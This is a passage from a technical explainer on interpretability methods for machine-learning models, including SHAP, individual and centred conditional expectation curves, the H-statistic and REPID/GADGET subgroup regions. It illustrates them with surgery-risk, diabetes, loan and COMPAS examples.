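The other evidence for interactions is a ranking by permutation importance, which measures how far the AUC falls after shuffling one input's values among the patients. In the second forest, the product of age and ASA class ranked first, with 19.1% of the total importance, and five product inputs together accounted for 49.9%. Joachim and colleagues infer that the most important risks are "complementary rather than additive".

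A forest can use a product input even if the two inputs don't interact. Among patients in the same ASA class, age times ASA class is age multiplied by a constant. Once a tree has split the patients by class, it can use the product in place of age, and SHAP then attributes an ordinary effect of age to the product. Something like this seems to have happened here. ASA class and age ranked first and third by SHAP in the first forest, but both fell below the 5% cut-off in the second, where their product ranked first.

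The team's check for overlapping inputs supports this reading. The variance inflation factor of an input is 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of its variance that the other inputs can predict. For age it was 142, so the other inputs could predict 99.3% of its variance. Such values are typical for models with product terms, as Joachim and colleagues say, but they also make it close to arbitrary which of the overlapping inputs gets the credit. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes the same problem for SHAP, whose ranking of two correlated inputs with equal effects flipped about half the time.

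A forest can learn interactions without product inputs, so the drop in test AUC doesn't prove that interactions are absent. A direct measure of interaction strength, computed on the first forest, would be better evidence than the shares. In an additive model with a steadily rising curve, an input's rank correlation with its SHAP values is exactly 1. In the first forest, the correlations for the four most important inputs were between 0.84 and 0.91 in absolute value, which is consistent with some interactions but not clearly with dominant ones.

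### From attributions to changed inputs

Suppose a surgeon takes Patient C's SHAP value to mean that a shorter operation wouldn't have changed the predicted risk. This is the kind of inference that the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues rules out in general. Two models with debt as their only input show how it works. Debt ratios run evenly from 0 to 1, and the predictions follow straight lines between the values shown:

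| Debt ratio | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

Both models predict a risk of 0.30 for an applicant with a debt ratio of 0.5, and both have an average prediction of 0.25, so the attribution is 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05 in either case. More debt raises the predicted risk in model A and lowers it in model B. The attribution doesn't show which model the lender uses, but one extra prediction at a debt ratio of 0.6 would.

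The theorem extends this to any attribution value and any behaviour near the person, because the model's predictions elsewhere can rise or fall to offset it. This needs three conditions:

- The attribution method has the two properties described in the first section, as SHAP does.
- Some of the comparison population has values of the input outside the neighbourhood in question. Otherwise there is no "elsewhere" to adjust.
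- The class of possible models is flexible enough to combine the chosen behaviour near the person with two straight pieces further away. Ordinary neural networks are. A random forest produces steps instead of straight pieces, so it doesn't strictly qualify, but one can adjust its distant steps in the same way.

The conclusion is an inequality for any rule that uses only the attribution to decide between two behaviours, such as rising and falling:

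specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here sensitivity and specificity are the rule's worst-case chances of being right about rising and falling models. If a rule correctly identifies each rising model at least 80% of the time, there is a falling model that it identifies correctly at most 20% of the time, so its worst-case performance is no better than that of a coin weighted to answer "rising" 80% of the time.

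Real models may not be worst cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random. Under mild conditions, the attribution and the slope had opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time. The researchers also trained ten neural networks on each data set and shifted inputs by up to 10% of their range. SHAP predicted whether an increase would raise the output about as well as guessing. On tabular data, the plain gradient (the slope of the model at that point) sometimes did much better.

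In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), whether an explanation is informative depends on what the user already knows about the class of possible models. The paper also shows that explanations that are uninformative individually remain uninformative together, however many there are. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) notes that the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is about complicated functions, and proves that standard attributions also fail on some very simple ones if a group of inputs is correlated. It proposes attributing predictions to groups of inputs.

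Sweeps avoid the problem, but the number of predictions they need grows quickly with the number of inputs that change together. For ten inputs and a model of limited steepness, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes about 20,000 predictions to detect whether small changes to the inputs matter with over 90% sensitivity.

### Importance and influence

Främling (2023), in *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*, traces much of the confusion to vocabulary. In decision theory, importance is how much changing an input can change the outcome. Influence is how far the input's current value moves the outcome from some baseline, which is what Shapley values measure. For example, a course's importance to a student's average grade is its number of credits. Its influence can be determined only by comparing the student's grade in it with a baseline,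 such as the class average.

Främling measures importance directly from an individual curve:

contextual importance = (highest − lowest prediction on the curve) / (highest − lowest possible output)

A second number, contextual utility, measures how far up that range the current prediction lies, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the self-employed applicant with a debt ratio of 0.5, the curve runs from 0.10 to 0.60, so the importance of debt is 0.50. If high predicted risk is the top of the scale, the utility of debt is also 0.50, while its influence is 0.

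One of Främling's test cases is the model 0.4x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.2x₃ + 0.1x₄, with every input at its average of 0.5. All four influences are 0, and the importances are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The Shapley values, which the software estimated by sampling, changed sign at random from run to run. In another case, a model gave an eight-year-old boy on the Titanic a 63.6% chance of survival. The Shapley value for sex was only −0.07, but changing his sex to female would have raised the prediction by 33 percentage points.

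Contextual importance is also limited, because it uses only the top and bottom of the curve. A single extreme value that no similar person could have may determine the score. Two curves with the same range also get the same score, even if one rises steadily and the other jumps at a threshold, so it helps to look at the curve itself.

### SHAP dependence plots

Defenders of SHAP can answer that a single attribution isn't meant to show a range of values, and that a doctor may only want to know why one prediction differs from the average. The SHAP dependence plot does show a range. It has one dot per person, with the input's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. Joachim and colleagues drew one for ASA class, but they based their argument for average curves on the separate SHAP values of three patients.

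A dependence plot can show how an input's effect differs between people, which an average curve hides. Lundberg and colleagues fitted a mortality model to data on 14,407 Americans and plotted SHAP values for systolic blood pressure. At a pressure of 180, where an average curve would have a single value, the dots were spread out vertically because high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. Lundberg and colleagues also split each SHAP value into the input's own effect and its interactions with other inputs, which revealed that the gap in predicted risk between men and women was largest at about age 60.

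The spread is real, but its size is hard to interpret because an interaction's credit is shared between inputs. In the loan model, the dots fall on two lines:

| Rise per unit of debt | Salaried | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's own curve | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| SHAP dependence plot | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Average curve | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The SHAP lines are halfway between each group's true line and the average curve. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) reports the same effect in an example where an input has a slope of 3 in one group and −3 in the other. The Shapley values had slopes of 1.5 and −1.5 until they were recalculated within each group.

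The plot can even mislead readers about the direction of an input's effect. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, give an example from a heart disease model. Among one patient and the 50 most similar patients, SHAP values for age rose with age, so a doctor would assume that the model would predict more risk if this patient were older. But when Günther and colleagues varied the patient's age, the predicted risk fell as age rose. Changing age also changes the SHAP values of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, and the plot for age doesn't show those changes.

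In an additive model this can't happen, and the plot has the same shape as everyone's individual curve. For other models, Günther and colleagues suggest adding two lines that mark the largest and smallest change in prediction among all the similar patients as age varies. If the lines are far apart, the plot isn't a guide to what happens when age changes. This works, but it uses the individual curves.

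### Average curves as a basis for guidelines

A guideline covers all patients, so it needs a statement about all of them, which an average curve provides. Joachim and colleagues add that GRADE, the standard framework for weighing medical evidence, also works with effects across a population. They are right that average curves suit guidelines better if the only alternative is one patient's attribution, and this would be true for any data set.

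GRADE, however, is meant to weigh mostly the effects of treatments, ideally measured in trials. An average curve shows how the model's average prediction changes when one column of data is edited. For example, one of the complications the forest predicts is a transfusion for bleeding, and patients who start with a low hematocrit sooner reach the level at which doctors give blood. This alone could explain part of the rise in predicted risk below a hematocrit of 38%, and the curve can't show how much treating anaemia before surgery would help.

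The paper labels the model's scores uncalibrated, meaning that the heights of the curves don't match real complication rates. The three example patients have predicted risks of 34%, 44% and 59%, in a population where 6.67% have complications. These scores look like the output of a forest trained with equal weight on patients with and without complications. If so, the correction formula from the gambling case turns them into about 3.6%, 5.4% and 9.4%. A hospital that took "45% to 58%" literally would badly misjudge the risk of a long operation.

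Even the relative effect is uncertain. In the first forest, the average curve for operating time rises from 0.430 to 0.609, or 0.73 in log-odds. In the second, it rises by only 0.098 in log-odds. For a patient with a real risk of 6.67%, the first rise would increase the risk to roughly 13% and the second to 7.3%. Some of the gap arises because the second curve leaves out extreme operating times. The product inputs may explain more of it. The methods section doesn't mention updating them, and if the sweep changed operating time but left "operating time × ASA class" unchanged, it held part of the effect fixed.

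The threshold isn't stable either. The curve from the first forest bends at 120 minutes, but the team describes the curve from the second as nearly a straight line. The confidence bands don't cover this variation between forests, because they come from 50 random samples of 2,000 patients each, apparently all run through the same fitted forest.

Joachim and colleagues call their thresholds a proof of concept and want better, externally validated models before anyone uses the thresholds. In the meantime, they could do a simpler check with their half a million recorded operations: plot the actual complication rate against operating time, separately for groups of patients in similar health, and see whether anything changes at 120 minutes.

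## Diabetes: individual curves that the average hides

The surgery study relied on average curves. Goldstein and colleagues showed how much such curves can hide. One of their examples is a model of diabetes in women of the Pima, a Native American people in Arizona. The researchers started with simulated data, where they knew the right answer.

### Opposite effects that cancel out

The simulated outcome follows the formula

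Y = 0.2X₁ − 5X₂ + 10X₂ · [X₃ ≥ 0] + noise

where the bracket equals 1 if X₃ is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. The three inputs are independent and run evenly from −1 to 1. When X₃ is negative, Y falls by 5 for each unit of X₂. When X₃ is zero or more, Y rises by 5 instead. About half the cases are on each side, so the average slope is zero.

Goldstein and colleagues generated 1,000 cases from a formula, fitted boosted trees to them and varied X₂ across its range. About half of the individual curves rose and half fell, forming an X, so the average curve was almost flat and X₂ appeared to have no effect on the prediction. At X₂ = 0.8, for example, the formula gives roughly 4 for half of the cases and −4 for the other half, which average to 0.

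The average curve for X₃ is flat too. As X₃ passes 0, Y changes by 10X₂, so Y rises by 6 for a case with X₂ = 0.6 and falls by 6 for a case with X₂ = −0.6.

If an analyst ranks inputs by how much their average curves vary, this kind of cancellation can put the ranking in the wrong order. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* proposes an alternative index, which takes the standard deviation along each individual curve and then averages over the curves. For the same formula without noise, the results are:

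| Input | SD of the average curve | Mean SD of the individual curves | How much those SDs differ between cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.000 |
| X₂ | 0.003 | 2.908 | 0.000 |
| X₃ | 0.010 | 2.505 | 1.449 |

X₁ is the most important of the three inputs when judged by the average curves, but the other two are more than 20 times as important when judged by the individual curves.

The paper treats a gap between the first two columns as a sign of interaction, and a large value in the last column as another. An analyst needs both, because each can miss an interaction that the other detects. For X₂ the last column is 0, because the rising and falling lines are equally steep. In the toy loan model there is no gap. The standard deviation for debt is 0.029 along a salaried applicant's curve and 0.144 along a self-employed applicant's, with a mean of 0.087. The average curve also has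 a standard deviation of 0.087, because both groups' curves slope upwards and don't cancel when averaged. The paper's rule that equal values mean no interaction would miss this interaction, but the last column would reveal it with a value of 0.058. If the gap and the last column are both 0, the curves are parallel.

### Centred and derivative curves

People differ in their other inputs, so their individual curves usually start at different heights, which makes the shapes of the curves hard to compare. Goldstein and colleagues suggest two ways of redrawing them.

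A centred curve shows how far each prediction has moved from a common starting point:

1. Choose a reference value z* of the swept input. Goldstein and colleagues found the lowest or highest value in the data easiest to interpret.
2. Subtract each person's prediction at z* from that person's whole curve, which gives hᵢ(z) − hᵢ(z*).
3. Plot the results, which all pass through zero at z*.

If one woman's predicted risk rises from 0.10 to 0.15 and another's rises from 0.60 to 0.80, both centred curves start at 0, but the first ends at 0.05 and the second at 0.20. In a model without interactions, all the centred curves lie on top of one another.

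In one of the paper's examples, a random forest predicts house prices in Boston neighbourhoods. The average curve for the age of the homes is nearly flat, but the centred curves spread out by up to about 14% of the range of prices. Goldstein and colleagues coloured the curves by number of rooms. Predicted prices tended to rise with age in neighbourhoods with more rooms per home than the median, and to fall in the others.

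Few people have the lowest or highest value, so the model's predictions there are often its least reliable. When one of these is the reference value, an odd prediction there shifts a person's entire centred curve. In *REPID*, Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022) instead subtract each curve's own mean, which depends less on any single prediction.

A derivative curve shows the slope of the individual curve:

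1. Smooth each individual curve.
2. Estimate its slope at every grid value.
3. Plot the slopes and, in a panel underneath, their standard deviation across people at each value.

Without interactions, all the slopes fall on a single line. In the loan model, the slopes would form two horizontal lines, at 0.10 and 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.20 at every debt ratio. The lower panel is most useful when an interaction affects only part of the range. For X₃ in the simulation, the slopes differ only between about −0.025 and 0.025, where the predictions jump.

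The smoothing in step 1 matters a lot for forests and boosted trees because their individual curves are staircases, with zero slope on each step and no defined slope at the edges. The height of a derivative curve depends partly on the smoothing method, so it's safer to use the plot to see where the slopes differ than to read exact values from it.

### Skin thickness and diabetes

The diabetes data cover 332 women, of whom 109 had the disease. Goldstein and colleagues fitted a random forest with seven inputs, including glucose, blood pressure and age. They tested it on each woman using only the trees trained without her data, and it misclassified 22% of the women. This is better than predicting that nobody has diabetes, which would misclassify 33%.

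They varied the thickness of the skin fold over the triceps, a rough measure of body fat, and plotted centred curves in log-odds. The average curve clearly rises, as a doctor would expect, since obesity is a major risk factor for diabetes. Someone who saw only the average curve would probably conclude that the forest's predicted risk rises with skin fold thickness for women in general.

The individual curves don't support that. For many women, predicted risk stays flat even at high thickness, while for others it rises much more than the average does. The derivative curves differ across the whole range, most of all just above 30 mm. The average misleads here even if no effects cancel out because, as in the loan model, it falls between people for whom the input matters a lot and people for whom it hardly matters.

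When Goldstein and colleagues coloured the curves by age, the ones that rose most belonged mainly to younger women. It is tempting to infer that body fat is a bigger risk for the young, but the plot is poor evidence for this. Goldstein and colleagues mention in a footnote that the effect of high thickness in these women is an extrapolation, so the most striking curves on the plot are also the ones with the least data behind them. (The dots that mark each person's real value make such stretches easy to spot.)

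The sweep also leaves body mass index, another of the seven inputs, unchanged. It shows what the forest predicts for a woman with thicker skin folds and the same body mass index, but gaining weight would also raise her body mass index.

The plot's log-odds scale may also exaggerate the difference. Young women usually have a low risk of diabetes, and small changes in a low risk look large in log-odds. A rise of two percentage points adds 1.12 to the log-odds when it is from 0.01 to 0.03, but only 0.08 when it is from 0.50 to 0.52. Drawing the same curves in probability would show how much of the fanning out remains.

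### Interactions that depend on the scale

Whether a model has an interaction depends on the scale of its output, because curves that are parallel in log-odds generally aren't parallel in probability. Suppose a different diabetes model is perfectly additive in log-odds, and going from the thinnest to the thickest skin fold always adds 1.5. Three women with different starting risks would have these predictions:

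| Risk at lowest thickness | Risk at highest thickness | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.08 |

If b is the slope of a curve in log-odds, its slope in probability is

b · p(1 − p)

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a risk of 0.50, 0.09 at a risk of 0.10 and about 0.01 at a risk of 0.01, so anything else that changes a woman's risk also changes how steeply her curve rises. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains that, for this reason, a logistic regression (a model that adds up its terms in log-odds) can have interactions in probability even without an interaction term.

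The scale can even determine whether two risk factors seem to strengthen or weaken each other. Suppose that people with neither factor have a risk of 0.01, people with only factor A have a risk of 0.05, and people with only factor B have a risk of 0.10. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives the formulas for three common scales, and each implies a different risk for people with both factors if there is no interaction:

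| Scale | How the effects combine | Risk with both factors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Add the differences in risk | 0.14 |
| Log-odds | Multiply the odds ratios | 0.37 |
| Log of the risk | Multiply the risk ratios | 0.50 |

An actual risk of 0.25 with both factors would be higher than expected on the probability scale but lower than expected on the other two.

*Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity* (2023) analyses real data on the effects of smoking and asbestos with three regression models. The model that adds probabilities detects an interaction, while logistic regression and the model that multiplies risks do not. These results are compatible because the models define interaction differently.

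The right scale depends on the question. Probability is the better scale for a clinic that wants to know where a change in risk would mean the most extra cases. Log-odds are better for understanding how a logistic regression works, because the model adds up its terms on that scale. A random forest averages its trees' outputs, so it has no special connection to log-odds, and for a forest like the one for diabetes it makes sense to draw both plots.

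### The line-up test for additivity

A flexible model can fit interactions to noise, so some of the fanning out in a plot may come from chance. The line-up test from the first section checks for this. In full, it works as follows:

1. Fit an additive approximation a(z) + b(c) to the outcomes, where z is the swept input and c stands for all the others. The function b can include interactions among those other inputs.
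2. Subtract the fitted values from the real outcomes. The differences are the residuals.
3. Create a new data set in which everyone keeps their inputs, and each outcome is the fitted value plus a residual picked at random.
4. Fit the original type of model to the new data and draw its individual curves.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are 19 such plots, hide the real one among them, and ask a viewer to pick the one that looks different.

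Guessing succeeds one time in 20, which is where the test's 5% level comes from. Stronger evidence would require more plots.

Goldstein and colleagues tried the test on data from a depression trial in which 156 patients received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine. Their model predicted each patient's symptoms after 15 weeks from the treatment and 37 other inputs. Switching the treatment input hardly changed the average prediction, but it changed individual patients' predicted scores by between −3 and +3 points on the Hamilton scale of symptoms. That 6-point spread is almost 20% of the range of scores in the data. The model generally predicted milder symptoms with therapy for married patients and with the drug for unmarried patients.

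The real plot stood out clearly from the other 19. This is good evidence that the treatments' relative benefit differs between patients. It doesn't show that marriage is the reason, because the test covers interactions between treatment and all 37 other inputs at once.

The result of a second test was much less clear. A neural network predicted tasters' ratings of 5,000 white wines, and its individual curves for pH rose for high-alcohol wines and mostly fell for the others. But one of the 19 simulated plots looked very similar to the real one, and Goldstein and colleagues call the evidence modest. Without the line-up, the wine plot would have looked about as convincing as the depression plot.

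They didn't report a test for the diabetes forest. Their procedure is for numerical outcomes, and adding a random residual to a yes-or-no diagnosis doesn't produce another diagnosis. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, describe a version that would work. The additive model gives each person a probability, and a random draw using that probability decides the outcome. With only 109 cases of diabetes, chance could plausibly explain some of the differences between the women's curves.

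### The H-statistic

A plot of 332 individual curves is hard to read because the lines overlap, and with thousands of people the analyst has to plot only a sample. Colouring the curves by the value of a second input can help identify an interaction, but each plot can test only one candidate, so the diabetes model would need six plots for skin thickness alone.

Friedman and Popescu proposed a number for each pair of inputs instead. For inputs x and z, shift the two average curves g(x) and g(z) and the two-input surface g(x, z) so that each has a mean of zero over the people in the data. Then

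H² = sum of [g(x, z) − g(x) − g(z)]² / sum of g(x, z)²

where both sums run over all the people, with their real values of x and z. The numerator uses the same subtraction as in the surgery case, and the denominator measures how much the surface varies in total. If the two inputs don't interact, H² is 0.

In the loan model, let x be the debt ratio and let z be 1 for the self-employed and 0 for the salaried. The predictions have a mean of 0.25, and the rest splits into three parts:

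| Part | Formula | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 0.30(x − 0.5) | 0.0075 |
| Employment | 0.20(z − 0.5) | 0.0100 |
| Interaction | 0.40(x − 0.5)(z − 0.5) | 0.0033 |
| Total | | 0.0208 |

So H² = 0.0033 / 0.0208 = 0.16, which means the interaction accounts for 16% of the variance in predictions. Some authors report H instead, which is 0.40 here and makes the same interaction sound bigger. The scale matters again, because H² for this model is only about 0.10 in log-odds.

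It is hard to say whether 0.16 is high. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* points out that nobody has established what counts as a high value. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) adds that H can exceed 1 and can be unstable when computed on a sample of the data. Analysts often have to use a sample because the number of predictions for each pair of inputs grows with the square of the number of people.

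A more serious problem is that H² measures an interaction relative to the inputs' own effects, so weak effects inflate it. If the loan model's debt and employment effects were half as large and the interaction were unchanged, H² would rise from 0.16 to 0.43. In Goldstein and colleagues' simulation, X₂ and X₃ have no average effects, so H² for that pair is 1.

Herbinger and colleagues showed this in simulations with known interactions. When they shrank one input's own effect, its H value rose even though its interaction hadn't changed. In another setting, two interactions had H values close to 1, although one was twice as strong. H is therefore a risky way to rank interactions.

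When inputs have no effect, the numerator and denominator of H are both close to zero, so their ratio can be almost anything. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) reports a test with ten inputs, in which only x₁ and x₂ interacted and five inputs were noise. H ranked two pairs of noise inputs highest and missed the real interaction. Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021) used the same formula with a random forest in *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*. This time H detected the real interaction, but it gave high values to many pairs of noise inputs too.

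Inglis and colleagues drop the denominator and take the square root of the mean squared interaction. For the loan model this gives 0.058, or about 6 percentage points of risk, and halving the other effects doesn't change it. In their test, most of the false interactions disappeared. But when they gave two of the inputs a correlation of about 0.92, a moderate false interaction appeared between them even with the new measure. Friedman and Popescu had already warned that correlated inputs can produce false interactions, because a model can often represent one input's curved effect equally well as an interaction with a closely correlated input.

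Inglis and colleagues also applied their measure to a model of cervical cancer risk, using records of 858 patients. The strongest interaction was between age and number of pregnancies. The number of sexual partners and the number of sexually transmitted diseases had a moderate interaction score, but the surface for those two inputs was flat and showed no interaction. The surface for any pair with a high score is therefore worth drawing before trusting the score.

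H has no set threshold, so Friedman and Popescu estimate how large it gets by chance. They generate data sets from an additive model, fit the full model to each, and compute H every time. An H value well above all of these is evidence of a real interaction. This works like the line-up test, but it compares numbers instead of relying on a viewer. The main drawback of both is that they require refitting the model many times. Herbinger and colleagues instead split people into groups with similar curves, which also identifies the interacting input.

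### Moving several inputs together

An individual curve changes only one input, so it can miss the combined effect of small changes to two inputs. *Explaining Machine Learning Predictive Models through Conditional Expectation Methods* (Ruiz-España, Arnal and colleagues, 2026) extends the curve to handle this. The method moves one input in small steps around a person's value, within a narrow range such as 5% of the input's full range on either side. At each step, it also tries small changes to the other inputs and keeps whichever change raises the prediction most. A second search keeps the changes that lower it most. Together, the searches produce an upper and a lower curve around the person's own.

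Two scores summarise the plot:

- **Stability** is 1 minus the difference between the highest and lowest predictions on the ordinary individual curve within the range.
- **Uncertainty** is the average gap between the upper and lower curves.

In the loan model, a self-employed applicant with a debt ratio of 0.5 gets predictions between 0.325 and 0.375 when the ratio is varied from 0.45 to 0.55, so stability is 0.95. For a salaried applicant, stability is 0.99.

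One of the paper's simulated cases shows why the second score is useful. The model had two inputs, with stability of 1.00 and 0.84. Raising the first by 0.22 and lowering the second by 0.19 cut the predicted probability by at least 0.6, although, judging by stability, neither input seemed able to change it much.

The uncertainty score is harder to interpret when a model has more inputs. In a model of Californian house values, the average number of bedrooms in one neighbourhood had a perfect stability of 1.00 but an uncertainty of 0.87. That uncertainty probably comes mostly from income, because the search could also change the neighbourhood's income category over its whole range, and income had by far the lowest stability of the seven inputs. Four other inputs had almost the same uncertainty, presumably for the same reason.

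The name is also misleading, since the score measures how sensitive a prediction is to changes in the inputs, not how likely the prediction is to be wrong. When the outcome is rare, stability can stay high even if the predicted risk changes by a large proportion. If a small change in the inputs doubles a patient's risk from 0.02 to 0.04, stability is still 0.98.

Ruiz-España and colleagues acknowledge that their search can create unrealistic combinations of inputs and can get stuck before it finds the true extremes. In one of their plots, the "maximum" curve runs below the ordinary individual curve, which could not happen if the search were complete.

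## Reoffending: separate curves for subgroups

COMPAS is a commercial tool that courts in the United States use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica collected the scores and criminal records of several thousand defendants, and researchers use the data to study whether risk models treat groups differently. An average curve can hide such differences, and a plot of hundreds of individual curves is hard to read.

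A compromise is to divide people into groups, called regions, using simple rules such as "over 32 with more than four prior crimes". Each region then has its own average curve, called a regional curve.

### Grouping people by the shape of their curves

Herbinger and colleagues call their method REPID. An ordinary decision tree groups people with similar outcomes, while REPID groups people with similar individual curves:

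1. Sweep one input for everyone and subtract each curve's own mean, so that the curves differ only in shape.
2. At each grid value, take the distance between each person's centred curve and the group's average centred curve, and square it. Add up the squares over all people and grid values.
3. Pick another input and a cut point, such as age 30. Divide the people there, repeat step 2 in each part using that part's own average, and add the two results.
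4. Do the same for every possible cut on every other input, and keep the cut with the smallest total.
5. Treat each part as a new group and return to step 3, until a stopping rule ends the search.

If uᵢ(z) is the centred curve of person i and ū(z) is the group's average, step 2 computes

D = sum over all i and z of [uᵢ(z) − ū(z)]²

Only interactions with the swept input contribute to D, so it is 0 for an additive model.

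In the toy loan model, sweeping the debt ratio over 0, 0.5 and 1 gives these centred curves:

| | x = 0 | x = 0.5 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | −0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Self-employed | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average | −0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |

Each applicant's curve is 0.10 away from the average curve at both ends and meets it in the middle, so the distance per person is 0.10² + 0² + 0.10² = 0.02. After a split by employment, each curve matches its own group's average, so the distance is 0. A split by month of birth would leave the distance at 0.02, because each group would still contain equal numbers of both kinds of applicant.

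The share of D that a cut removes also measures how strong the interaction is. Unlike the H-statistic, it doesn't go up when the inputs' own effects are weak.

Herbinger and colleagues tested REPID on 500 simulated cases with six inputs, where the slope of x₂ was −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on x₁ and x₃. They fitted a random forest and varied x₂ to get a prediction curve for each case. REPID first split the cases on x₃, which removed 83.5% of the disagreement between the curves. It then split both groups on x₁, which removed another 14%. These shares are close to the 80% and 20% in the formula used to simulate the data. REPID never split on the three irrelevant inputs.

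### When to stop cutting

The analyst can limit the number of levels in the tree, set a minimum number of people per region, or require each cut to remove at least a fraction γ of what the cut above it removed. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* recommends three to six levels and a γ between 0.1 and 0.25.

Values of γ in this range can be too strict. In the simulation above, the two cuts on x₁ removed 7.4% and 6.6%. Even with γ at 0.1, a second cut would have to remove at least 8.35%, so the search would stop after the cut on x₃ and miss a real interaction. A strong interaction at the top of the tree can therefore hide weaker ones, so it's worth rerunning the search with a much lower γ.

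### Four regions of defendants

REPID sweeps one input at a time, so a model with five inputs could need five different sets of regions. The same paper introduces GADGET, which adds up the distances for several swept inputs and finds one set of regions for all of them. GADGET can also use SHAP values or accumulated local effects instead of individual curves.

The team applied GADGET to 3,373 African-American and Caucasian defendants from the COMPAS data. They used five inputs: age, number of prior crimes, whether the current charge was a felony or a misdemeanour, ethnicity and gender. The model was a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier whose predictions usually change smoothly with the inputs.

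The SVM predicted whether a defendant had a high or low COMPAS risk rating, not whether the defendant reoffended. The curves therefore describe an imitation of COMPAS and aren't evidence about who commits crimes. The team adds that they aren't evidence about how COMPAS works internally either. For example, if COMPAS uses facts that the SVM doesn't have, the SVM may use ethnicity as a substitute for them.

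Before splitting, the team checked which inputs had more disagreement between curves than chance would produce. Their procedure, PINT, shuffles the outcomes among the people, refits the model and measures the disagreement again, which they repeated 200 times. An input passes if its real disagreement is larger than in 95% of the shuffled versions, and all five inputs passed.

On the overall average curves, predicted risk falls with age. It rises steeply with the number of prior crimes up to about ten, then declines slightly. The type of charge makes little difference. Predicted risk is slightly higher for African-American defendants and for women.

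GADGET split the defendants by age, at about 32, and then by prior crimes, between four and five:

| | Up to four prior crimes | More than four prior crimes |
|---|---|---|
| **Up to about 32** | Risk starts high and falls quickly with age; larger gaps by ethnicity and gender | Risk falls slowly with age; small gaps |
| **Older** | Risk is low and stays low; small gaps | Risk falls slowly with age; larger gaps |

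The overall age curve describes most of these defendants poorly. It understates how quickly predicted risk falls with age for young defendants with short records and overstates how much age lowers it for those with long records.

The four regions removed 86% of the disagreement. The team measured this on the same defendants they used to fit the SVM and choose the regions, so the figure could be lower for new defendants. It also mostly reflects age and prior crimes, because GADGET adds up squared distances over grid values and a yes-or-no input has only two. If age has 20 grid values and straight-line curves, a given difference between two people's age effects counts nearly four times as much as the same difference between their ethnicity effects. The percentage could therefore be high even if the curves for ethnicity still disagreed.

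The share of disagreement removed varied in other data sets. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, a single split between working days and other days removed 88%. For a spam filter with 57 inputs, the team first narrowed the list to 12, and dividing the data into five regions then removed 67%.

### Gaps by ethnicity and gender

The team suggests that the larger gaps in two of the regions may come from a bias the model learned. The plots' probability scale could also produce this pattern. The small gaps are in the regions where predicted risk is probably nearest to 0 or 1. As in the diabetes case, a given step in log-odds changes the probability least there. If being African-American added 0.5 to every defendant's log-odds, the gap would be 0.12 at a risk of 0.50 but only 0.03 at a risk of 0.05. Drawing the regional curves in log-odds would show how much of the pattern remains. Changing the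 scale wouldn't make the gaps harmless, since a small change in predicted risk is most likely to flip the rating of people near the middle of the range.

A sweep of ethnicity also misses any bias that comes through other inputs. If the police have recorded more crimes for one group than for another that behaved the same way, the difference is in the number of recorded prior crimes, which the sweep holds fixed.

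GADGET could have split on ethnicity or gender but didn't. This doesn't show that the SVM treats the groups alike, because the method centres the curves and so ignores constant differences between groups. If a lender's model added 0.10 to the predicted risk of everyone in one ethnic group, the centred curves would not change, and the search would not split by ethnicity as a result. The average curve for ethnicity would show the difference.

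A split on a protected trait can be misleading too. Suppose the toy loan model does not use ethnicity, but 80% of applicants in group A and 20% in group B are self-employed. Splitting by ethnicity would cut the distance per person from 0.02 to 0.0128, because it partly separates the two job types. The regional curves for debt would rise by 0.42 in group A and 0.18 in group B. A reader could easily conclude that the model penalises debt more than twice as heavily in group A, although applicants with the same job type and debt get the same prediction whichever group they are in.

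The search will split on employment if it can, because that split removes all the disagreement. But an analyst who has left employment off the list of permitted splits would get the misleading regions. Sweeping ethnicity itself is a good check. If every individual curve is flat, the model doesn't use ethnicity.

After a split by gender, each region contains only men or only women, so the plots within a region can't show a gap between men and women. GADGET counts the variation in gender's effect as removed, which gives such splits an automatic advantage when gender is one of the swept inputs. To see the gap, a reader has to compare uncentred curves between regions.

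Herbinger and colleagues give an example of regions defined partly by sex. They fitted a random forest to data on 891 passengers of the Titanic and varied age. The average curve for predicted survival fell until about age 20 and then flattened. REPID removed 64% of the disagreement. Splits on sex accounted for 28 of those percentage points, passenger class for 17, fare for 13 and port of embarkation for 6. Predicted survival stayed high at all ages for women who had paid a high fare or travelled in the upper or middle class, and fell with age for poorer women. For men in the middle and lower classes, it dropped sharply between childhood and their twenties.

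REPID split by sex because age affects the predictions differently for men and women. Women also had higher predicted survival at every age, but that difference did not cause the split.

### How stable the regions are

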